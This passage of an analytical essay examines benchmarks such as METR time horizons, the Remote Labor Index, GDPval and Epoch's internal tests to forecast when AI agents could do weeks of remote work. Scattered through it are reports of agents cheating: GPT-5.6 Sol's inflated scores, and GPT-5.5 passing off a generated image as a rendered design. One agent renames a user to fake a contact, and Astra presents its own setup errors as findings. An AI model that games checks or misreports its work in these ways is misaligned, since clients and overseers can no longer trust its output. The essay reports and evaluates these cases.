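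These dates assume that the starting values are about right, that the doubling time stays constant, and that the slope of the curve stays the same, so that the 80% horizon remains about a fifth of the 50% horizon. The last assumption is weaker than it looks. Thomas Kwa, a main author of the original paper, wrote for METR in January 2026 that the 80% figure is not an independent measurement. METR's curve has only two adjustable numbers, so results on very hard tasks can change the 80% horizon even if the agent does no worse on easier ones.

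A competent employee might be expected to succeed more than 80% of the time, and Kwa noted that some work is worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR can't say when agents will be that reliable. Kwa estimated that measuring a 99% horizon would require about 300 highly varied tasks in each band of task length, more than the entire January suite. Far fewer than 1% of those tasks could contain errors, or even a perfect agent would fall short of 99%. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to follow a similar trend, since the 50% and 80% trends have been so alike.

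Kwa also stood by the paper's main forecast, which used the slower trend and put a one-month horizon, or 167 working hours, in 2030. At the recent rate, a horizon of 40 hours would grow to 167 in a little over seven months, around the beginning of July 2027. That date depends on whether the faster growth of the last two years continues. Growth might also speed up further, because an AI that could do anything a person can would have no upper limit on its horizon, and growth would have to speed up at some point before such an AI existed. Kwa accepted that argument but thought there was little data on when the speed-up would come or how sharp it would be.

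### Few long tasks, and few that anyone has timed

The measurements are weakest for long tasks, which matter most for the prediction. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) acknowledges that the tasks behind the original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less. The January suite had 31 tasks of at least eight hours, up from 14, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of the human times across the whole suite are an expert's estimate because METR had no valid measurement.

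Using estimates is understandable, because paying several engineers to spend a week each on the same task is expensive, and some of them will fail. But an agent's "40 hours" may then partly reflect someone's guess about how long a task would take, and software engineers often guess this badly.

There were also too few tasks that the best agents failed. The suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least once and four reliably, according to Cotra. METR estimates the 50% horizon from how success rates fall as tasks get longer, so an agent that succeeds on almost every task provides little data for the estimate. This is why the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite.

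The November update helps by adding longer tasks. But Faisal reports that the human times in the new suite are mostly estimates, so METR has not solved the problem of timing long tasks.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a post on the forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) independently reran METR's analysis, treating the human times as uncertain instead of exact. This widened the intervals around the models' horizons by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Including failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after ten hours is evidence that the task takes longer than that. Kwa had explained that METR left out failed attempts because people often failed for irrelevant reasons.

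Because the horizon is growing exponentially, even an error of a factor of 2.3 in today's estimate moves the forecast by only a few months. If Astra's horizon is really 17 hours instead of 40, it needs another 1.2 doublings, which take 4.3 months at the recent rate. The 50% horizon would then reach three work weeks in September 2027 instead of May. If the true horizon is 92 hours, it would get there in early January.

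An error in the doubling time is more serious, especially for the 80% horizon, which has further to grow. ErnestScribbler's doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But the check could not test whether METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people. If it did, their times would make those tasks look too short, and correcting this could change the doubling time.

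Kwa thought that errors in the human times would have little effect on the long-run trend. The longest tasks are about 10,000 times as long as the shortest, so even a two- or threefold error at one end barely changes the slope. But he passed on his colleague Tom Cunningham's concern that this might not hold for the acceleration in 2025. Recent models differ mainly in how they perform on long tasks, and most long tasks lack measured times. If experts systematically overestimate how long these tasks take, some of the acceleration is not real. This is the best reason to give the slower column of the table some weight, even though the faster rate fits the recent data better.

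### Whether an hour always means the same thing

METR fits its curve on the assumption that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for an agent by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this with data from 228 tasks and 26 models. They replaced this straight-line relationship with a spline, a flexible curve that can bend to fit the data. They then checked their predictions on groups of tasks left out of the fit.

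The spline was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, meaning that longer tasks in that range were hardly any harder for the agents. A model could therefore increase its horizon tenfold, from three minutes to 30, without improving much, but the next tenfold increase, to five hours, took a much larger improvement. The revised estimates differ most for the GPT-4 generation of models, and for some of them the new horizon falls outside METR's original 95% interval.

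This weakens the extrapolation less than it might seem. Outside the flat stretch, difficulty was nearly linear in the logarithm of human time, and for the strongest models the old and new methods gave nearly the same curve. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth, and their direct estimates of each model's ability, once rescaled, matched METR's chart almost perfectly.

Their warning about longer tasks matters more here. The tasks they analyzed took people up to 30 hours, while the forecast extends to tasks of 120 hours, or three working weeks. Difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate over that range. If three-week tasks turn out to be little harder than one-week tasks, the horizon could pass three weeks almost as soon as it passes one. It could stall if three-week tasks involve some new kind of difficulty, such as keeping a design consistent after the requirements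 change.

Cotra gives a reason to expect the easier case. A typical one-hour task, such as fixing one failing test, is hard to divide because each step depends on the last, but a month-long software project usually divides fairly well into pieces that different people can build at the same time. She suggests that many such projects are collections of tasks that take a few weeks each. If agents could consistently do 80-hour tasks, some could manage larger projects by splitting them up while others did the pieces, and good records would replace a single worker's memory.

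Cotra doubts that this would work completely. Dividing a six-month project so precisely that nobody needs to understand the whole might take two months, and people benefit from a sense of the larger aim that the task list doesn't capture. But she expects it to work for a surprisingly large class of software projects, partly because agents are cheap and don't tire of documentation.

METR's measure leaves out work that splits easily into independent pieces, while Aschenbrenner's remote worker can split up a project however it likes, provided that the finished work is good. Agents might therefore complete some weeks-long projects before their measured horizon reaches weeks. Cotra mentions agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler (a program that translates C code into machine instructions), each of which would take a person many weeks or months. Both projects had exceptionally precise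 specifications, which are rare in office work.

Human time is also a poor guide to difficulty in some kinds of work. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found only a weak relationship between human time and success when it tried the method on video understanding. OpenAI found no relationship between a job's price and a model's success on SWE-Lancer, a set of paid software jobs, and Kwa said he still didn't know why. Project length does not predict failure on commissioned freelance projects either. In such fields, "a three-week horizon" would have little meaning, because an agent might fail a two-hour job and complete a two-week one.

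Even where the curve fits, it describes results without explaining them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) applied METR's method to a collection of math puzzles solved by programming. The ranking of models stayed almost the same, and the horizons were of similar size, when the paper used a different curve in which success decays exponentially with human time. The paper concludes that a horizon summarizes performance on a particular benchmark and would change with the people, the tasks and the mix of attempts.

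### How cheating can add months of apparent progress

METR estimated the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at about 11 hours if runs in which the model cheated counted as failures, and at more than 270 hours if they counted as successes.

The two estimates differ by a factor of about 25, or 4.6 doublings, which is more than 16 months of progress at 3.6 months per doubling. The low estimate is slightly below the one for the older Opus 4.6, while the high one is nearly seven work weeks and would satisfy any reading of Aschenbrenner's "weeks". The gap can be this large because only failures show where the agent's ability runs out. If cheating turns most of the failures on long tasks into successes, the curve hardly declines over the range of task lengths in the suite, and it crosses 50% far beyond the longest task that anyone has set.

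The lower figure, 11 hours, is the better one for judging the prediction, because a project finished by cheating does not count. But it may underestimate what Sol could have done without cheating. Counting a run as a failure because Sol took a shortcut assumes that it would have failed without the shortcut, when it might have completed the task properly.

METR's reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating before publishing a score, but they may miss some cases or judge them inconsistently. This becomes more likely as tasks get longer, because reviewers have more work to inspect and agents have more opportunities to cheat. Undetected cheating is also a problem for employers, most of whom have nobody assigned to review everything an agent did.

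### Cleaner tasks than most jobs provide

METR has repeatedly warned that its time horizons do not measure how much of a job an agent could take over. An eight-hour horizon, it says, would not mean that AI can automate all jobs, or even that it can do eight hours of an experienced professional's ordinary work.

METR's tasks are self-contained so that they are fair to both the people and the agents. The people it hires are therefore like a freelancer or a new employee who has never seen the project. Someone who knows the project would often be faster, because much of a newcomer's time goes into finding out how things work.

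This comparison is quite fair for an agent's first day. But Aschenbrenner's remote worker is supposed to complete projects that would take an established employee weeks of independent work. If that employee works three times as fast as a newcomer, her three-week project would take the newcomer nine weeks, or 360 hours, and an agent would need a 360-hour horizon to match her. Starting from 40 hours, that takes 3.2 doublings, and the 50% horizon would get there in November 2027 instead of May. Good onboarding could help the agent as much as it helps a person, which would make the adjustment smaller. METR's tasks don't test whether it does, because they leave onboarding out.

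The tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They have a definite goal and automatic scoring, and they don't require the agent to deal with other people. METR's original paper found that agents did worse on messier tasks. METR later found that their results dropped substantially when it judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring, since code can pass every test and still be unacceptable to a colleague.

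None of the tasks in the suite that Kwa discussed involve a conversation with a person. He pointed out that this makes very long horizons hard to interpret. A person on a three-year project normally gets feedback from a manager along the way, and METR's results don't show whether an agent with a three-year horizon would need the same feedback or none. The same uncertainty applies to a three-week horizon, because an employee who works alone for three weeks has usually asked a few questions first.

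The prediction also covers far more than software. METR's follow-up work in other fields found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. Horizons in mathematics were about the same as in software, but horizons for tasks that required an agent to use a computer by sight were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models perceived the screen poorly. At 3.6 months per doubling, closing a gap of that size would take about 19 to 24 months, measured against software's current level. Agents have since become much better at reading screens, so the gap may have narrowed. It had not closed by June 2026, when Claude Opus 4.7, the successor to a model with a 12-hour horizon in software, still failed all the longest *OSWorld 2.0* tasks.

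AI models are better at software than at other work partly because reinforcement learning works best when answers can be checked, and METR's tasks have to be checkable too. Kwa conceded that this makes it hard to build a test that does not overstate the models' abilities. Any task with automatic scoring could also be used to train models, so METR would have to design more realistic tasks than the AI companies do, with far less money. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, Epoch AI found a recent speed-up on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that progress on work that is harder to check may not have accelerated in the same way.

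### Work that calls for judgment

METR responded by adding tasks that no program can score. In one, a model designs a new evaluation of AI systems that METR could use in its research, and METR's staff judge the result. They considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

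The evaluation task is unusually relevant to the prediction because METR's own researchers design evaluations as part of their job, largely at a computer, and Aschenbrenner's bar for AGI included the work of an AI researcher. A new hire who spent weeks on such a project and produced nothing colleagues could use would be a disappointment. Many people would also fail at the task, but an employer would not hire most of them for this job.

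METR rated recent models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" for the best models a year earlier. This is hard to reconcile with the finding that none of the evaluations was useful, unless the bar is lower than what METR would want for its own research. An agent may now be able to produce a respectable draft that an expert would still have to rethink.

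METR has only a few of these tasks, and they don't yet provide anything like a doubling time. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the November update, told MIT Technology Review that work of this kind is much harder to study and especially to quantify. He expects trends to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has long argued that benchmarks exaggerate what AI can do in practice, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the results.

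Judgment may improve along with everything else, but lag by a year or two. The jump from "clearly below" to "borderline above" in a year is consistent with that. But the extrapolation to May 2027 is based on tasks with checkable answers, so it gives no date for other tasks. An agent given a precise specification seems likely to be able to do three weeks of a programmer's work independently before the deadline, at least half the time. METR's evidence is too limited to support a date for researchers or managers, whose hardest task is often deciding what would be worth three weeks of work.

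## Tests on commissioned professional work

In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI introduced the Remote Labor Index (RLI), which tests agents on freelance projects such as animated advertisements and architectural drawings. Most of METR's tasks can be scored by a program, but the RLI uses human judges because no program can determine whether a client would accept this kind of work. The best agent at the time did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026 the best score was 41.3%.

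This is rapid progress, on a much wider range of work than METR covers. But the best agent still fails on most projects, even though they leave out much of what makes an office job difficult, such as working with colleagues and adapting to changing instructions.

### Real projects with a professional's result

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) bought most of the projects for *Remote Labor Index* from people who had already done them. They hired 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork, who had worked an average of 2,341 hours there, and paid about $41 for each sample of past work. They added some projects from outside Upwork and rejected many that were incomplete or unsuitable, leaving 240 projects.

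Each project consists of a written brief, the input files, and the work the professional delivered. The projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including video, computer-aided design, games, audio, architecture and data analysis. Together they took the professionals over 6,000 hours and cost almost $144,000. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200, but a few very large projects raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633.

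Most of the projects are therefore much shorter than the 80 hours that "weeks" of work would require. The completion times follow a log-normal distribution (their logarithms form a bell curve), so with this median and average, about 8% of the projects, or roughly 18, would have taken at least 80 hours.

The index leaves out work that requires talking to a client or belonging to a team, and work whose results take months to appear, such as improving a website's search ranking. Its projects are therefore easier than many remote jobs. But they are harder than freelance work as a whole, because the index also leaves out content writing, much of which models could already do.

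Three evaluators compare the agent's files with the professional's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's files as the commissioned work. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but a design could satisfy every item and still look amateurish. They told evaluators to overlook any minor omission in the agent's work that the professional had also made.

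The evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but high agreement is expected when agents fail almost everything. Two evaluators who each accepted 2.5% of the work at random would agree about 95% of the time. The researchers' audits are better evidence that the grading was accurate. The researchers rechecked every success. They also regraded a random sample of 50 comparisons and found no good work that the evaluators had wrongly rejected.

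An evaluation took 11.4 minutes on average, which was long enough to spot typical early failures such as an empty file or a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Evaluators may need longer to find a subtle mistake in a good-looking architectural model. Mazeika and colleagues expected evaluations to take longer, and evaluators to disagree more, as the agents improved.

The first six agents tested scored between 0.8% and 2.5%. The highest scorer, a general-purpose agent called Manus, completed six projects worth $1,720, or about 1.2% of the total value of all the projects. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the agents' deliverables and missing parts in 35.7%. The few successful projects were mostly in audio, images, report writing and interactive charts.

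### How the best score reached 41%

| Best model | Date | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 4.2% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% |

The July results come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, which also reports scores of 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. Fable 5's initial score of 16.1% covered only 218 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before the evaluators could finish. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, Fable 5 would still have scored 14.6% if it had failed every remaining project.

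The testers also gave the agents a much better setup in July 2026. In 2025, the computer-use scaffold stopped after an hour by default, and the average deliverable cost $2.34. In 2026, each agent had up to 24 hours per project and a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, including Blender for 3D work and Audacity for sound. It could run commands or operate the programs through the screen, and it could use a powerful graphics processor when a project needed one. The budget was $50 per project, or $150 for the more expensive Fable 5.

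The testers also added a second agent as a critic, because agents tend to overrate their own work. The critic opens the files, takes screenshots and compares the result with the brief, as a demanding client would. The first agent then revises its work until the critic approves it or the money runs out.

Better models probably account for most of the rise. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a review for Epoch AI, reports that the testers had already installed more software and greatly extended the time limit before they tested Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 still scored only about 4%. In July, Fable 5 scored almost twice as high as Opus 4.8 with the same kind of setup, though Fable 5 had three times the budget.

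The July budgets were low by professional standards, but failures raise the cost of each acceptable result. If Fable 5 had spent its full $150 on every project, each acceptable result would have cost about $950, compared with an average of $633 for the professionals. At Fable 5.2's success rate, the same budget would come to about $363 per acceptable result. Neither estimate includes the time a person needs to check the results.

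The November figure comes from Anthropic's comparison of its new model with competitors. Hinchcliffe (2026), in *The Looming Labor Cliff*, reports scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, about 21.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. He notes that the leading score has doubled roughly every three months, but that this pace may not last. Two more doublings would take the score past 100%, so the pace can't last long.

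The odds of success, meaning successes divided by failures, have no such ceiling. They rose from about 0.026 in October 2025 to 0.70 in November 2026, doubling every 2.6 months. At that pace the automation rate would reach 80% in late May 2027. But this estimate depends heavily on one model. If Opus 5.5 had been the best model in November, the odds would have doubled about every 3.6 months, and the rate would not reach 80% until January 2028. Either date could be too early if the remaining projects need abilities that the agents have barely begun to acquire.

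### One project, from brief to refusal

One client wanted to redesign a bathroom and asked for a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and photorealistic pictures of the new room. They supplied a dozen files, including site photographs, measurements and a scanned cadastral plan (the official drawing from a property register).

An architect would normally build a 3D model from the measurements, choose the materials and lighting, and have the software render the pictures from the model. The pictures then show a room that a builder could construct, and if the client wants to move the sink, the architect can change the model and render them again.

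The brief asked for a picture of the design, but GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom. Its 3D model was a crude, misshapen block without surface materials. Submitting the generated picture was clearly cheating. A client who approved it would have approved a room that was not in any plan, and might not have found out until the builder needed to know where to put the pipes.

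Of the three models in the July test, Fable 5 produced the most accurate floor plan and the most detailed 3D model, but the Center for AI Safety judged that a client would not accept its work as finished. The Center came to the same conclusion about Fable 5's 60-second advertisement for a tree-care company and its engagement ring, which looked good until one examined the prongs that hold the stone.

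### An automated judge that accepted too much

Human evaluation is slow and expensive, so the Center for AI Safety tried to replace it with a judge built from a leading AI model. The judge opened both sets of files in real applications and decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The researchers calibrated it on four earlier agents, adjusting a single threshold until it accepted about 3% of their work, as human evaluators had. They then tried it on two newer models.

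| Model | Accepted by people | Accepted by the automated judge | Overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% | 2.9 times |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% | 2.3 times |

At GPT-5.5's rates, people would have accepted 15 of the 240 projects and the judge about 43, so at least 28 of the judge's acceptances would have been wrong. Other reasonable thresholds gave similar results.

An empty file is easy to recognize as a failure. To reject GPT-5.5's 3D bathroom project, however, a judge has to open it and inspect its geometry, and the judge, like the agent, was bad at using the software. Better models may have made failures harder to detect by producing work that looks finished but fails on closer inspection.

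The judge still ranked the models almost correctly, so it could help track which model is ahead, but it could not measure how much of the work a client would accept. The critic in the July setup probably has a similar weakness. The testers chose budgets that would usually be large enough, so the critic must have approved many projects that people then rejected.

An employer who hopes to save on supervision by having one agent check another's work may find that the second agent approves the first one's mistakes, at least where checking means operating complicated software. Someone with professional skills would have to review the result, which would use up some of the time saved.

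### Longer projects were not harder

The professionals had recorded how long each project took, so the Center for AI Safety could also test the assumption behind METR's time horizons, that agents succeed less often on work that takes people longer. On the Remote Labor Index, success rates instead stayed level or rose slightly as projects got longer.

METR's curve would be almost flat if fitted to such results, so a 50% time horizon would mean very little. The Center for AI Safety concluded that time horizons fit this range of work poorly and kept the automation rate as its main measure.

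Whether agents can do a job seems to depend more on the kind of work than on the amount. The agents could not transcribe a piece of music, which is quick for a skilled musician, or playtest a game that runs in real time. They could finish some digital art and programming in minutes, where a person would need hours.

The finding is not conclusive. GPT-5.5 succeeded on 15 projects and Opus 4.8 on 20, which leaves only a few successes in each range of project length. A gentle decline in success rates on longer projects would therefore be easy to miss. The freelancers also reported their own hours, and errors in those reports would make any real decline look smaller. Brand and Burnham found the hours fairly credible, because longer projects had also earned the freelancers more money.

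If the pattern holds for Fable 5.2, it would complete about 41% of projects regardless of their length. That would include about seven of the roughly 18 projects that took a person at least two work weeks, but it would also fail more than half of the jobs a person could do in an afternoon. Managing longer tasks would then not be enough to make agents drop-in remote workers, because some short tasks would still need a person.

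### Office work in three other tests

OpenAI's GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine industries that contribute most to the US economy. Experts devised 30 tasks for each occupation, or 1,320 in total. The average task takes a professional seven hours. In one task, an account manager at a medical equipment company prepares a quote from a price list while following international health standards. The agent usually produces a single document or spreadsheet. Experts then compare it with a professional's version, without knowing which is which, and choose the better one or call it a tie.

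When OpenAI released GDPval in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied about 48% of its comparisons. By February 2026, according to Brand and Burnham, GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% (60% wins and 14% ties).

GDPval-AA, a separate version run by Artificial Analysis, compares models with each other. In its February form, an AI model judged the work and no human work was included, so the test can rank models but can't show how they compare with professionals. *Claude Opus 5 is a workhorse* reports that Opus 5 scored 1,861 points on the second version, more than 100 ahead of Fable 5. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

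APEX-Agents, from the company Mercor, has 480 tasks in investment banking, management consulting and corporate law, which take experts about two hours on average. The agent has to find the relevant documents in a folder that also contains duplicates, half-finished work and files about other clients. For example, it may have to decide whether the information exposed in a data breach counts as personal data under European law, when the folder also contains other countries' privacy laws. An AI judge checks the answer against a list of facts, which is much easier than judging a floor plan. The best score was 24% when Mercor introduced the test in January 2026, and Opus 4.6 reached 30% in February.

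Of these tests, TheAgentCompany most closely resembles working in an office with other people. Frank Xu, Yufan Song and others, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, released it in December 2024. It simulates a small software company with a chat system, shared files, a code repository and a project tracker, and language models play the agent's colleagues. Its 175 tasks include programming, recruitment, finance and administration, and some require the agent to ask a colleague for information. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed 24% of the tasks in the first round of testing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 30% in 2025. Even the 2025 result is too old to be of much use in judging today's agents.

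In one failure, an agent asked a colleague whom it should introduce itself to next, received a name, and then ended the task without contacting that person. In another, an agent could not find the right person in the chat system, so it changed another user's name to that person's.

| Test | Average human time | Who judges | First top score | Later top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 29 hours | People, against a professional's work | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3% (November 2026) |
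| GDPval | 7 hours | People, against a professional's work | 48% (September 2025) | 74% (February 2026) |
| APEX-Agents | 2 hours | An AI model, against a list of facts | 24% (January 2026) | 30% (February 2026) |
| TheAgentCompany | Not comparable | Mostly programs, at set checkpoints | 24% (December 2024) | 30% (2025) |

### Why the same model can score 71% and 2.5%

The later scores in the table come from different dates, so a comparison of one model is more informative. GPT-5.2 won or tied 71% of its comparisons on GDPval, according to Brand and Burnham, while Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists it at 2.5%. (The model ran at a higher effort setting on GDPval, but this is unlikely to explain much of the difference.)

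Task length doesn't explain the differences in scores well either. APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three tests with measured times, yet in February its best score was less than half of GDPval's best. The type of output matters more. GDPval mostly calls for research and writing, which suit language models, while the Remote Labor Index mostly calls for visual or audio work.

Scores also depend on how the tasks were selected. The Remote Labor Index left out much of the writing that models already did well, and Mercor used AI models to help make its tasks harder. GDPval mainly checked that a task was realistic and not trivially short. Some GDPval tasks have become easier with time because they ask the agent to look ahead to something that is now in the past, such as the energy market in the first half of 2025. Brand and Burnham found that about 5% of the tasks do this.

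Projects with several parts are also harder to complete acceptably than a single document. Suppose a client needs five things from a project and will refuse it if any one of them is bad. An agent that gets each part right 80% of the time, independently of the others, will satisfy the client on 0.8⁵, or 33%, of projects. At 90% per part the figure is 59%, and at 95% it is 77%. Real projects don't fit these assumptions exactly, but the example shows how an agent can do most of the work well and still fail on most projects, and how a moderate improvement in each part can produce a sudden rise in the automation rate, like the one in 2026.

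Tools account for some of the difference as well. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the agents' Linux desktops, so the agents had to use weaker substitutes. Brand and Burnham suspected that the scaffold for APEX-Agents also hurt models' performance, because it gave them 79 special tools to manage when ordinary programming tools would often have worked better. These scores may therefore understate what a well-equipped agent could do.

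### What a self-contained task leaves out

Even a perfect score on these tests would not show that an agent could hold a job. Brand and Burnham argue that GDPval, APEX-Agents and the Remote Labor Index all give the agent a fixed set of instructions and take whatever it produces. An employee usually finds out what the manager wants by asking, showing a draft and asking again, and also has to know the company's policies and what else is happening there. GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also supply only the files the task needs, so the agent doesn't have to find them.

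Brand and Burnham therefore expect agents with high scores to be better assistants, with people spending less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking. They compare this to how coding agents have changed programming. By the tests set out for the drop-in worker, a perfect score on the Remote Labor Index would be strong evidence that an agent can do long projects alone, but almost no evidence about onboarding or working with colleagues.

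Mazeika and colleagues accept that the index leaves out teamwork and contact with clients, but they consider a high score more meaningful than Brand and Burnham do. They argue that an AI that could do all current remote work, without having been trained narrowly for the test, would probably have general abilities that carried over to new jobs. This is plausible for a system that could do everything, but less convincing for one that scored 80%, because the work it couldn't do might require exactly the abilities that a new job needs.

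Self-contained tasks are also a fairer test of freelance work than of permanent employment. A freelancer often receives a brief and some files from a stranger and sends back a finished product. An agent that did this well could replace some freelancers without learning how a company works, but the prediction was about a worker who joins the company.

Epoch AI tested agents on its own work, including graphic design and research planning, and held them to the standard it sets for its staff. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) found in *We tried to automate Epoch* that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would still have rejected the work or sent it back for revision on every task.

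In one task, Astra ran a small experiment on other AI models but allowed them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs could not return an answer. Astra then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Someone who read only its conclusions could have been misled, and finding the mistake meant going back through the setup. Fable 5.1 had many examples to learn from when it was asked for a chart in Epoch's style, but the chart it produced was too cluttered to be useful.

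The newer Fable 5.2 also fell short of the employee standard in Hong's November test, the same month it reached 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index. The two results are compatible because the index tests whether a client would accept a single piece of commissioned work, such as a logo, while Epoch needs someone who can also decide which experiment is worth running.

In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, from early 2026, the researcher Anson Ho estimated when agents would be able to do some of his own tasks, given two rounds of comments from colleagues. He gave even odds that an agent could rebuild an interactive website for a complex economic model by late 2027. He gave the same odds that one could analyze data and write a publishable article about it by late 2028 or early 2029.

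Fable 5.1 could usually make an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Epoch dropped this simpler task from the test and now partly automates it in its daily work.

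## Reliability over long stretches of work

At its 50% time horizon, an agent fails as often as it succeeds. It can still save an employer time. Suppose an expert needs 40 hours to do a project and four hours to check an agent's version. If half of the agent's attempts fail and the expert redoes those from scratch, the expert spends an average of 4 + 20 = 24 hours per project instead of 40. But this requires an expert who can recognize a failure and has time to repair it, and an employee who needed that much backup would not keep the job.

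Longer projects make this worse, because there are more chances to go wrong. How much worse depends on how errors accumulate.

### A constant chance of failing

The simplest model comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in the minutes a human expert would need. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way, so each agent has a half-life, which is its 50% horizon. If t is the length of the task and T is the 50% horizon, the chance of success is:

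P(success) = 2^(−t/T)

In Ord's example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's. An agent that can do a day's work therefore can't do two days' work as reliably just by carrying on.

Rearranging the formula gives the longest task that an agent completes at a success rate p, which is T × log₂(1/p). With a 50% horizon of 40 hours, roughly that of the best models in METR's November update, the 80% horizon is 40 × 0.322, or about 13 hours, and the 99% horizon is 40 × 0.0145 hours, or about 35 minutes. A three-week project of 120 hours lasts three half-lives, so the agent completes it 12.5% of the time. If an expert spends 12 hours checking each project and 120 hours redoing each failure, the average is 117 hours per project, only 3 fewer than without the agent.

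Agents also reach higher success rates later. Ord calculated that if horizons double every seven months, the 80% horizon reaches any given length about a year after the 50% horizon does, the 90% horizon about two years after, and the 99% horizon about four years after. At the recent rate of one doubling every 3.6 months, those delays shrink to about six, ten and 22 months. The 50% horizon would pass 80 hours in March 2027 and the 80% horizon in September 2027. The 90% horizon, which would suit an employer willing to accept one failure in ten, would get there around New Year 2028, just missing the 2027 deadline, and the 99% horizon would follow in January 2029.

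### Why the failure rate may not be constant

Measured 80% horizons are shorter than this model implies. The model puts them at about a third of the 50% horizon, but METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports between a sixth and a quarter. The gap may be larger on real work. Naam writes that the 80% horizon for tasks inside OpenAI grew far more slowly from June to October 2026 than an extrapolation of METR's chart would predict.

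Ord has since changed his mind. In February 2026, Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, accepted a new analysis of METR's data that adds a second number, k, to the formula:

P(success) = 2^(−(t/T)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, as before, and falls as the task goes on if k is below 1. The estimates of k were below 1 for every model and clustered around 0.6, while the estimate for people was about 0.37. The table compares both versions with METR's curve for an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, using the slope of 0.6 from the earlier example.

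| | Constant failure rate | Falling failure rate (k = 0.6) | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon | 13 hours | 6 hours | 8 hours |
| 99% horizon | 35 minutes | 2 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Success on a two-week project | 25% | 35% | 35% |
| Success on a three-week project | 12.5% | 26% | 28% |

An agent whose failure rate falls during a task would therefore do better on long projects but worse on short ones. It would complete about one in four three-week projects instead of one in eight, but an employer could trust it to be nearly perfect only on jobs of a couple of minutes. Ord found that the 99% horizons from the two better-fitting curves could differ by a factor of 20, and that the data could not show which curve was right. He called these horizons "deeply uncertain".

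The apparent fall may also be poor evidence of what happens during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of all tasks and 160 hours on the other half. It would complete 45% of 40-hour tasks overall. If one constant failure rate applied to all tasks, doubling their length to 80 hours would square the success rate, to about 20%. In this example the success rate would be 36%, because nearly all the remaining successes are on the easier kind of task, even though the failure rate stays constant within each task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* proves that a curve as shallow as the one in the table is compatible with a failure rate that falls, stays constant or even rises as the agent works.

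The same paper tested whether the early part of a long task is as easy as a short task. It gave Qwen3-8B, a small open model, chains of arithmetic in which each step used the previous result. The model got all 24 steps of a 24-step chain right in 697 of 800 runs, but when the same steps began a 48-step chain, it got them all right in only 573. Most of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt. A second model showed the same effect. Both models are much weaker than the best agents, so the effect may differ in size for those agents, but the result is a reason to doubt that a three-week project is only as hard as three one-week projects in a row.

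*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) comes closer to supporting Ord's original model. Across 10,664 runs on tasks of controlled length, a constant failure rate per step gave the best fit for 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In most of the others, a strong model was almost perfect up to a certain task length and then abruptly began to fail. An employer could work around that limit if it were the same for every job.

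### Catching mistakes before they spread

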